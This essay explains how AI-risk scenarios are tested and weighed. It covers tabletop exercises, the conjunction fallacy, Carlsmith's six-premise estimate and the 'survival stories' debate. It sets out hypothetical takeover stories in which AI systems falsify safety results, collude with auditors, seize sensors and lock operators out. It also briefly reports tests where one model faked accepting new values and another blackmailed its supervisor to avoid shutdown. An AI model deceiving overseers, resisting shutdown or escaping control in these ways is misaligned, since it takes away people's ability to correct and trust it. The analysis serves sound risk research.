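In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session of the AI Futures Project's role-play exercise with about a dozen players. One played the US President, another the President's chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved as fast as in *AI 2027*.

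Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its developers intend. The roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. As Adler points out, he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably all worse than a real one's.

AI Futures Project reported in 2025 that it had run about 35 exercises, that demand was spreading by word of mouth, and that two people said the experience had led them to change career paths. The exercise can be persuasive, but playing through the *AI 2027* timeline for an afternoon doesn't test that timeline, and some players may leave more convinced of it than the game justifies.

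RAND's exercises take two hours and require no preparation, so that RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". He counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in the programme's first year or so. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players act as members of the National Security Council advising the President, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack on robots, drones, driverless cars and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are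 spreading through the world's computer networks. Notetakers record which judgments the discussion depends on, which capabilities the players wish they had, and which plans they think should already exist.

The groups' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, players saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could do lasting damage. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance. Anyone writing a failure story in which "the United States responds" to an AI attack should therefore specify whom Washington blames and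 on what evidence.

The players also disagreed among themselves. When two groups discussed what to tell the public, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck systems needed to end the crisis.

Only 17 of the 50 players behind these findings were current or former government officials, fewer than one would expect from the setting. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, but the first three had only six among their 39 players. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

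RAND Europe has since tried the format with serving policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the ministers' own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government lost its leverage over the developer.

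The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, since nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They were also reluctant to act against a company they had publicly backed, and they depended on that company for information about its model's risks. Success stories often depend on a government acting within days of a warning. Given what happened in these sessions, writers of such stories should probably explain who declares the emergency and where the government gets its facts.

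### What role-play is evidence of

Role-play is most convincing when it produces a move the writer hadn't considered. In one of the war games for *AI 2027*, the players had their very capable AIs design lie detectors that worked on people. Each side in a treaty negotiation could then question the other's leaders every day about whether anyone was cheating, so the two sides could reach an agreement that neither would otherwise have trusted. The President also used the detectors to test officials' loyalty, found that many had only pretended to be loyal, and set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says he and his colleagues hadn't been thinking about this before. One game is enough to show that such a move belongs in the story, and a critic can then dispute whether the detectors would work.

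How often something happens in games is much weaker evidence. No team in 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deployment over safety. This seems to support the 40% reader, who expects a company to keep its lying model running when a rival is close behind. If the games were independent samples of how real companies behave, and each had even a 7% chance of a delay, the chance of at least one delay in 43 games would be about 96%.

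But the games share designers and rules, and the players, unlike real executives, have no customers to lose, can't go to prison, and know the game will be over by the evening. Pausing development may also leave a player with little to do for the next hour, which is a reason not to pause. Real executives have their own reasons to rush, including a great deal of money, so it is hard to tell whether the games overstate or understate how much they would rush.

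A facilitator's choice of rules can settle a dispute before anyone has played. The 1% reader and the writer of the invented story may disagree about whether the damaging test results would leak. Suppose a facilitator rolls a die in each of four rounds, and the test results leak on a six. The chance of a leak during the game is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. If they leak on a four, five or six, the chance is about 94%. The facilitator chose much of the answer when setting the rule, though the players may feel they have discovered how such a crisis goes. Many rulings are less deliberate, because a facilitator has to judge a dozen people's inventive plans in a few minutes.

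AI Futures Project has also run different versions of its exercise. In one, an unusually competent American government is alarmed about AI and leads an international agreement to pause it. In another, China's government is the competent and alarmed one. Someone who played both reports that the humans won the first easily and the AIs won the second easily. The player attributes the difference to China having much less leverage, since the United States has more computing power and international influence. In the first game, even trading partners like Brazil were afraid to support a Chinese counterproposal. In the second, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried.

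That claim about bargaining power is plausible, and useful to anyone writing a success story that begins in Beijing. But with only one game of each kind, we can't separate the effect of the premise from the effects of the players and the dice. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

Players' shared beliefs are harder to notice than the rules. If all the players think a superintelligence could talk a president into anything, nobody will challenge a facilitator who lets it happen. The same player who saw AIs win through persuasion wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. Letting a sceptic facilitate some sessions would help, as would asking all the players what they expect before they hear the premise.

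Organisers could look for a disagreement by running the same opening twice, once with each camp, and writing down every ruling. In the invented story, both runs would start in February 2029, when the testers report that the model falsifies its results. If the executives from one camp keep the model running and those from the other withdraw it, the camps disagree about how companies behave, since both groups had the same information. If both groups keep the model running while the testers' findings are secret and withdraw it once they leak, the camps agree about companies and should go on to argue about how likely a leak is.

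## Judging how probable a detailed story is

Even if every step of a draft survives comments and role-play, the story as a whole can be very unlikely. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because fewer futures fit it. For a story to come true, its first event has to happen, and its second, and all the others. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of that:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

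The probability of a longer story is a product of more terms. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So a reader who finds every step this likely should still think the whole story probably won't happen.

### Why detail convinces people

People misjudge the probability of even very short stories. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who was deeply concerned with social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

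The two psychologists also tested forecasts by questioning 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations in 1983. The psychologists also asked a similar question about oil, and asked students about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America.

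| Who answered | Event | Average estimate for the event alone | Added cause | Average estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Students | Deadly flood | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. The second group may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group hadn't thought of. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low, and the story helped the second group. But this doesn't excuse the students who chose between the two statements about Linda, because they saw both.

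A causal link makes the mistake more common. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% of another group made the equivalent mistake when asked about one man having had a heart attack and a second, unrelated man being over 55. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first judge how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher number then raises their estimate for the pair. Scenario writers are advised to make each event follow from the last, but doing so also makes readers more likely to overestimate the probability of the whole scenario.

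Ease of imagination has a similar effect, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. It is one reason AI Futures Project warns against getting attached to a single scenario. In a related experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, one group of students estimated that four pages of a novel contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing", while another estimated that they contain about five with "n" as the sixth letter. The second kind includes all of the first, but "ing" words come to mind more easily. Similarly, someone who has spent half a year writing about one catastrophe can picture it far more easily than futures nobody has written about, and may therefore overestimate its probability.

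Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to judge probability. A story makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the same plan failing. A well-written success story can therefore make its plan look safer than it is, even if the writer believes it.

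Statistical training and different wording make the Linda mistake somewhat less common. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it when they rated each statement on a scale, compared with 82% of undergraduates. People also make it less often when they think in counts instead of percentages. So it may help to ask a reader how many of 1,000 possible futures contain the first event, then how many of those also contain the second.

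### Striking out the details

The chain rule gives the probability of one exact path, but most readers care about the ending, and other paths can lead to it. A story can stand for a class of similar paths, whose probabilities add up. Showing that no company will hand its research over to AI in March 2028 rules out one member of the class, but if a company does so in 2030, the rest of the story could happen much as written.

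Writers could use this reply to excuse every mistake, so they need a way to tell which details matter. They can remove one detail at a time, or replace it with something more general, and ask whether the ending becomes less likely. If it doesn't, they can leave the detail out. They have reduced the story to its decisive steps when any further deletion would make the ending less likely.

The table does this for the invented story, with estimates that the 40% reader might give. Each estimate assumes that the events in the rows above it happened.

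| The story as written | Estimate | After striking out details | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In March 2028 a company hands most of its research to its models | 2% | At some point AI systems do most AI research | 95% |
| By the end of the year it makes a year's progress in a month | 20% | (struck out) | |
| In February 2029 testers find that the newest model falsifies safety results | 2% | A leading model pursues aims that nobody gave it | 80% |
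| With a rival three months behind, the company trains away the lies it can detect and keeps the model running | 30% | Its developer keeps it running, knowingly or not | 85% |
| By 2030 copies run the data centres and much of the army's logistics | 10% | Copies run things that people can't do without | 80% |
| In 2031 the copies lock their operators out for good | 10% | People can't take back control | 75% |

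Multiplying the estimates gives a probability of about one in four million for the story as written and 39% for the shorter version, and the same person can hold both views without contradiction.

The testers' discovery is the most dramatic scene in the story, but the ending doesn't need it, because a company that never notices the lies will keep the model running too. The 1% reader's objection assumed that the company had caught its model lying, so she now also needs a reason to think the company would catch the lies.

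The speed of takeoff is harder to classify because some readers think people would correct a slow takeoff in time. If deleting the second row lowers these readers' estimates for the rows below it, they should put it back.

It is also possible to delete too much. "AI becomes powerful and something goes wrong" sounds likely mostly because it could mean almost anything. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that nobody can estimate the probability of a catch-all category without a concrete idea of what might be in it. A sensible compromise is to keep two or three specific examples next to each general step, including the one from the original story.

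### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the probabilities of six premises about what happens by 2070 instead of writing a detailed story. The premises cover the decisive steps and concern AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

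| Premise | Probability given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek such power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
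| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. On the third, Carlsmith thought that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment, and that fear of regulation or liability would make companies hesitate. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the complete disempowerment of humanity.

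He treated the numbers as tentative. His result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain gets about 10% from his original numbers for the other four.

Some critics conclude that nobody should base policy on such figures, as in the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without waiting for agreement on their probabilities. That is a good reason to prepare for a scenario, but a planner with a limited budget still has to decide which scenarios to prepare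 for first.

Carlsmith's product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. But the bound depends on his own estimates, and if his 40% for the third premise is far too high, the true figure could be well below 5%.

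### Multiplying the ways to fail to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI doesn't destroy humanity because its goals prevent it.
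- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. The probability of that is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ways have already failed. If each way has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance of working, each has a 90% chance of failing, and the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 90% chance of working, the risk is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

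These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith considers the period to 2070. They also count a drastic fall in population or a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a future in which AI governs people who otherwise keep much of their freedom.

The arithmetic is the same in both methods, because each way to survive is a premise for catastrophe turning out false. But a doubtful reader can get very different answers depending on which list she doubts. Suppose she gives 10% to any speculative claim about the future. If she applies this to four premises for catastrophe, the risk is one in 10,000. If she applies it to the four ways to survive, the risk is 66%. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary by Kate Vredenburgh, describes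 the change to listing ways to survive as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asking what might save it.

A disagreement can also look larger or smaller depending on whether it is stated as a chance of survival or of destruction. If an optimist gives each of four ways to survive a 90% chance and a pessimist gives each 10%, the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's (99.99% against 34%). Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the factor of 6,561 to survival.

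Their method does usefully challenge optimists. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance and puts the total risk below 5% has to believe that alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time if both plateaus failed. A person who has only criticised failure stories may never have considered whether they believe that.

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc argues that the three philosophers have not shown that alignment is in serious trouble. They say that AI systems will probably have goals that conflict with ours, but Svarc replies that conflict need not end in destruction. Nation states also have conflicting goals, and anyone who claims that nation states will destroy humanity has to explain how.

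Cappelen and colleagues also appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. Svarc answers that this doesn't establish how much power an agent will want. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more isn't always better for him. To support their conclusion, they would need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI does best by seeking power even if doing so destroys humanity.

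Svarc also finds their evidence of alignment failures thin. In one case they rely on, a model asked an unnecessary question before doing some arithmetic.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that they meant to show only that an optimist shouldn't be so confident in alignment, not that it will fail. They accept much of what Svarc says about conflict, but point out that states deter each other because their powers are comparable, and those of people and a superintelligence may not be. They also cite newer tests, in which one model pretended to accept new values and another tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These tests are better evidence than the arithmetic case, though they don't show how a misaligned model would get from blackmail to destroying humanity.

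This dispute alone can greatly change the total risk. In one of the philosophers' examples, a reader assigns the four ways probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which leaves a 22% risk that all four fail. If Svarc persuaded that reader to raise the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, the risk would fall to about 4%.

Dung objects that the list of ways to survive may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AIs might exist, some of them misaligned and beyond human control, but none able to take over because the others would stop it. This is neither a plateau nor alignment, and it hardly counts as oversight by people. If the list leaves out real ways to survive, the method overestimates the risk, so Dung treats its result as an upper bound. He treats results like Carlsmith's as lower bounds and recommends using both. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound for the same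 event and period, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

The philosophers accept Dung's scenario as a fifth way and agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness or a better invitation. The list will rarely miss the real reason. But we know from experience why people skip parties, and nobody has experience of superhuman AI. How much a missing way matters also depends on how likely it is to work. A fifth way with a 50% chance of working would halve any of the risks above, while one with a 10% chance would lower 66% only to 59%.

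### Does splitting a claim into stages make it look unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned against both overestimating and underestimating how probable a detailed story is. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he uses the 1983 forecasting results to ask how many details people's favourite futurists add to their predictions. He has also described a "Multiple-Stage Fallacy", in which someone lists the stages an outcome requires, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies these to get a tiny probability.

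His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Trump had passed four stages by late March, and his chance on prediction markets was 75%. Silver's estimates for the last two stages implied a chance of at most 25%.

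One explanation is that when people imagine the earlier stages happening, they don't adjust their estimates for the later stages enough. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes an argument that Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates in the spring, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already been winning for months.

Suppose a failure story has four steps that all depend on how careful AI companies are. A reader thinks the companies are equally likely to be careless or careful, and that each step has an 80% chance if they are careless and a 20% chance if they are careful. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four chances gives about 6%. But each step that happens makes it more likely that the companies are careless, so the chance rises to 68% for the second step, 76% for the third and 79% for the fourth.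 Multiplying these by the first step's 50% gives the correct probability of the whole story, about 21%.

Readers of survival stories can also underestimate the risk from AI if they treat each way of surviving as independent of the others. For example, a reader might give both a ban and government oversight a 50% chance of working. But if the ban fails because governments can't cooperate, they may also be bad at overseeing AI.

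A second explanation is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can divide a near-certain event into 20 steps and conclude that it has a 12% chance. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives answers that are systematically too low for questions such as AI takeover.

One reply is that the chain rule is a theorem, so the method can't be wrong in itself. If the answer is wrong, either one of the numbers is wrong or the outcome didn't require all the stages. A critic therefore has to identify the faulty stage, not just point out that there are many. Silver's 2% may not even have been a bad forecast. *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes this and instead criticizes the chances he gave Trump for the final stages.

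Carlsmith knew about these problems and replied that short arguments have problems too. Some outcomes require many things to go a certain way, which is easy to miss when the only question is "Will AI take over?" To check his estimate, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was weak evidence, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. A better test would be to give the six premises to one group and the three to another.

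People can also inflate a probability by listing routes instead of steps. If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a modest-sounding 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 40%. Someone reluctant to give any route less than 5% can raise the total just by thinking of more routes. A long list of dangers therefore deserves as much suspicion as a long list of stages.

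## Comparing stories to find where two people part

Two people who give the same story very different probabilities can work out which step accounts for most of the difference. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, they can compare their estimates one step at a time:

1. Reduce the story to its decisive steps.
2. Word each step so that a stranger could tell afterwards whether it had happened, and add a date if the timing matters.
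3. Have each person write down a probability for every step, assuming that the earlier steps happened, without seeing the other's numbers.
4. Have each person multiply their own numbers and compare the product with the overall probability they gave at the start. If the two don't match, they should revise one of them.
5. For each step, divide the first person's number by the second's and take the logarithm. The step with the largest logarithm accounts for most of the gap.
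6. Split that step into smaller ones and repeat, until the two reach something that evidence could settle.

Suppose Anna and Ben do this with a three-step failure story.

| Step | Anna | Ben | Anna ÷ Ben | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do most AI research by 2040 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.06 | 4% |
| A leading model pursues aims nobody gave it, and its developer keeps it running | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 0.07 | 4% |
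| People lose control for good | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 | 1.48 | 92% |
| Whole story | 34% | 0.8% | 40 | 1.60 | 100% |

The two people nearly agree about the technology and how companies behave, so they would waste an afternoon by arguing about when AI will automate research.

A step's share of the gap depends on the order of the calculation if it is measured in percentage points instead of logarithms. Suppose Anna adopts Ben's numbers one at a time. If she starts with the third step, her total drops from 33.6% to 1.1%, and that step seems to explain 99% of the gap. If she adopts his first two numbers before that, her total is already 25.2% when she reaches the third step, which then explains only 74%. Ratios don't depend on the order, because adopting Ben's third number always divides her total by 30. Logarithms turn these ratios, which multiply, into numbers that add up, so each step has a fixed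 share.

Logarithms have drawbacks too. They give a gap between 2% and 0.02% as much weight as one between 100% and 1%, although the first would rarely change what anyone does. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so someone who gives a step no chance should be asked for the smallest probability they would bet on.

Two people who reach the same overall probability should still compare their estimates for each step. If one gives two steps 90% and 20%, and the other gives them 30% and 60%, both get 18% and may think they agree. But their estimates differ by a factor of three on each step, in opposite directions, and they would probably recommend different policies.

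The step with the largest share is only a possible crux. If Ben accepted Anna's number for the third step, his total would rise from 0.8% to 25%, whereas accepting both of her other numbers would raise it only to 1.1%. But perhaps no evidence would move him that far on the third step, so the two should split it. They might divide "people lose control for good" into three parts: the model spreads to systems that people can't do without, nobody notices in time, and attempts to remove it fail. If Ben gives two of these about the same probability as Anna does and the other almost none, they have narrowed their disagreement to that part. If he gives each part about 27% and she gives each about 84%, they probably disagree about something more general, such as how competent institutions are in an emergency, and splitting the step further won't help.

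### When a step means different things to each person

All this assumes that Anna and Ben are estimating the same event. Anna might think people have lost control once no government would accept the losses from switching the AI off, while Ben might think this happens only once nobody could switch it off at all. To check, each should give a probability for both meanings. If Ben gives Anna's meaning 55%, his total under that meaning is 23%, compared with her 34%, and most of the gap disappears.

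Differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

The word "takeoff" causes similar trouble. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time between human-level and superintelligent AI, and calls it moderate if it takes months or years. Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Suppose a company's AI systems become superintelligent over three years, but the company keeps them to itself and the economy grows as usual. Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff, but it isn't a slow one by Christiano's definition. Two people who expect this could therefore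 assign very different probabilities to "takeoff is slow".

A subtler problem is that people may imagine the earlier steps differently. Anna may picture AI systems taking over research in 2028, and Ben may picture it in 2039, after another decade of safety work. Both can give this first step a high probability, but their different dates then lead to different estimates for the third step, so they seem to disagree about control. They can fix this by agreeing on a year for the first step and estimating the later steps again.

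### When each person believes a different story

Anna and Ben started from the same story, but often each person has their own failure story, and the steps don't match up. Clarke and Martin dealt with this in 2021 by comparing seven published stories of AI takeover. They defined takeover as misaligned AI systems making the most consequential decisions about the future. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* is a brief guide to their work.

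Three variables distinguish most of the stories: whether AI abilities jump suddenly or improve gradually, whether one system or many end up in charge, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. In outer misalignment, developers train the AI on an objective that doesn't capture what they want, and the AI pursues it. In inner misalignment, the AI comes out of training with a goal other than the training objective.

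| Story | Speed | Dominant systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (two versions) | Sudden | One | Outer in one version, inner in the other |
| Flash Economy | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner |
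| Soft takeoff to decisive advantage | Gradual | One | Either |

In the classic story, the brain in a box, one system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In the Flash Economy, several systems do so within months and divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves. In the last story, by Daniel Kokotajlo, many misaligned systems work in the economy until one buys more hardware, improves itself faster than the others and defeats them. The table also helps show where a safety measure would be useful. For example, a plan for AI systems to monitor one another is of little use to someone who expects a single system to pull far ahead.

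Three of the stories have identical entries, and Clarke and Martin separate them by how bad the training objective is. They compare the objective to a window, made up of human feedback and figures such as unemployment, through which the AI sees the world. The AI tries to make things look good through the window. In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, the window is wide, so faking the view is difficult, and Clarke and Martin think there is perhaps an even chance that the AI systems leave some people alone. In his *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the window is narrower. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, people patch that problem and others like it, and eventually the AI systems seize the sensors. In Andrew Critch's Production Web, the AI systems maximise output and don't need people's approval, so extinction is the only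 likely outcome.

When the window is narrower, people lose control sooner and see more accidents beforehand. Stories with more accidents therefore have to assume stronger competition to explain why nobody stopped. A reader who rejects Production Web but accepts *What failure looks like* may simply think that companies would respond to serious accidents.

The three variables matter less to the overall probability of catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, whose six premises gave a probability of about 5%, said he meant them to cover basically all of these cases: inner and outer misalignment, one system or many, and fast or slow takeoff. So two people can agree on all six of his numbers and still imagine different stories.

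The table also leaves out a lot, including war fought with AI. Assuming AI causes an existential catastrophe, AI safety and governance researchers in one survey gave about half of the probability to the brain in a box and the two parts of *What failure looks like* combined, and about a quarter to war and misuse.

### Turning the variables into questions

Clarke and Martin's second article, which Martin wrote with Clarke's help, examines what else has to be true for each story to work. It covers four topics, which are easy to put to a reader as questions.

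| Question | Sudden stories | Gradual stories |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions have to go wrong? | Building one system, and perhaps releasing it | Deploying AI widely, and responding badly to warnings |
| Would companies keep deploying AI after visible accidents? | It hardly matters, because there is no time | Yes |
| What does an AI need in order to take over? | Enough ability to win from almost nothing | Less ability, because it already runs factories and other infrastructure |
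| Can people correct misaligned behaviour by trial and error? | They have no time to try | Often for a while, but not for good |

People who find the sudden stories absurd usually object to the third row, while people who find the gradual ones absurd usually object to the second. The two kinds of story need different assumptions, so a good argument against one may not weaken the other.

People's answers to the second question often depend on which historical case they have in mind. If they think of nuclear weapons, they expect governments to hold back, because the danger was obvious and a mistake would have brought immediate retaliation. If they think of climate change, they expect delay, because the benefits of burning fuel came at once while the damage came later and fell mostly on others. It is more useful to ask how soon after deployment AI would cause harm, and whether that harm would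 affect the company responsible, than to argue about which analogy is better.

The last question is about what Martin calls the "hackability" of alignment, meaning how easily people can correct misbehaviour by trial and error. He argues that the worst case is in the middle, where fixes work on weaker systems and then stop working on stronger ones, because the early successes persuade people to hand over more power. If trial and error always works, people can fix each problem as it comes up. If it never works, there will be a series of early accidents that nobody can fix, which may frighten people into slowing down.

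This makes it harder for events to settle the argument. Suppose a company catches its model lying in 2028 and retrains it, and the lying stops. An optimist takes this as evidence that trial and error works, but a pessimist who expects the middle case also predicted that the lying would stop. They would learn more by agreeing on a harder test, such as whether a fix developed on one model still works on a much more capable successor when testers check for lies that the training didn't target.

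Varying the answers also produces new stories. When Martin assumed that taking over requires very little ability, he got a story in which an AI no more capable overall than its rivals takes over with a single trick, such as exceptionally good manipulation. A reader who rejects all seven published stories may still find one of these variants plausible.

### Three cruxes about AGI

Clarke and Martin assume in their stories that highly capable AI agents will exist. Many people doubt this, or doubt that such agents would change the world quickly. Sarma and colleagues cover these doubts in their RAND review and trace experts' disagreements about AGI to three cruxes.

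The capability crux is whether today's deep learning methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether AGI will require fundamentally new methods. People who think the current methods are enough point out that performance has improved predictably as computing power has grown by several orders of magnitude. Critics think these systems lack something essential, such as a model of the world or an understanding of cause and effect. Some add that such systems couldn't invent their own replacements, which would also rule out most takeoff stories. Better benchmark scores won't settle this, since both sides expect them. Sarma and colleagues would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle genuinely new kinds of task.

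The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy once it existed. Those who expect slow change cite regulation, liability, the need for robots and factories, and the decades electricity took to raise productivity. Those who expect rapid change reply that AGI, unlike electricity, could work on the obstacles to its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues think this crux may be hard to resolve gradually, because weak economic effects so far are compatible with both views. People's impressions don't help much either. In a trial with early-2025 coding tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

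The takeoff crux is how fast AI improves after it reaches human level at key tasks, and whether outsiders could see the improvement in time to respond. Some people expect years of visible progress, and others expect a burst of a few months inside a laboratory. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more, even after AI has automated the research. The best evidence would be the share of AI research that AI systems do, but much of that data is private. A rising share also isn't conclusive, because companies might need that automation just to keep progress at its old rate.

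The cruxes can interact. If capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories while adoption stays slow, the economy will look normal until late in the process. Someone who expects slow diffusion will feel vindicated, while someone who fears a hidden takeoff won't be reassured.

Clear definitions and shared evidence don't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. So sending an opponent another article may not help much. It is better to ask what they would expect to see next year if they were wrong. People can also accept the same forecast but want different policies because they value different things, and comparing probabilities won't reveal that difference.

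*List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page, takes the splitting further than RAND does. It lists smaller questions beneath larger ones and treats the innermost questions as the cruxes. According to the page, these debates rely on very few examples, mainly AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and often come down to intuitions that an outsider can't examine.

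### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

Both examples came up when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about takeoff in the autumn of 2021. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published the chat logs almost unedited, and summarises Christiano as expecting developers to scale up existing technology over the coming decades, with effects that grow gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that it would probably arrive as a surprise, and that it would very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

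Christiano wanted to turn this into predictions. In the September exchange, he and Yudkowsky started with Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Christiano expected its commercial value to start small and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two. They considered a bet on whether its income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but didn't find a fair way to measure this.

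Next they discussed whether the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky doubted it because he expected regulation to keep AI from affecting the economy much, but he could win a bet on it only if the world ended first.

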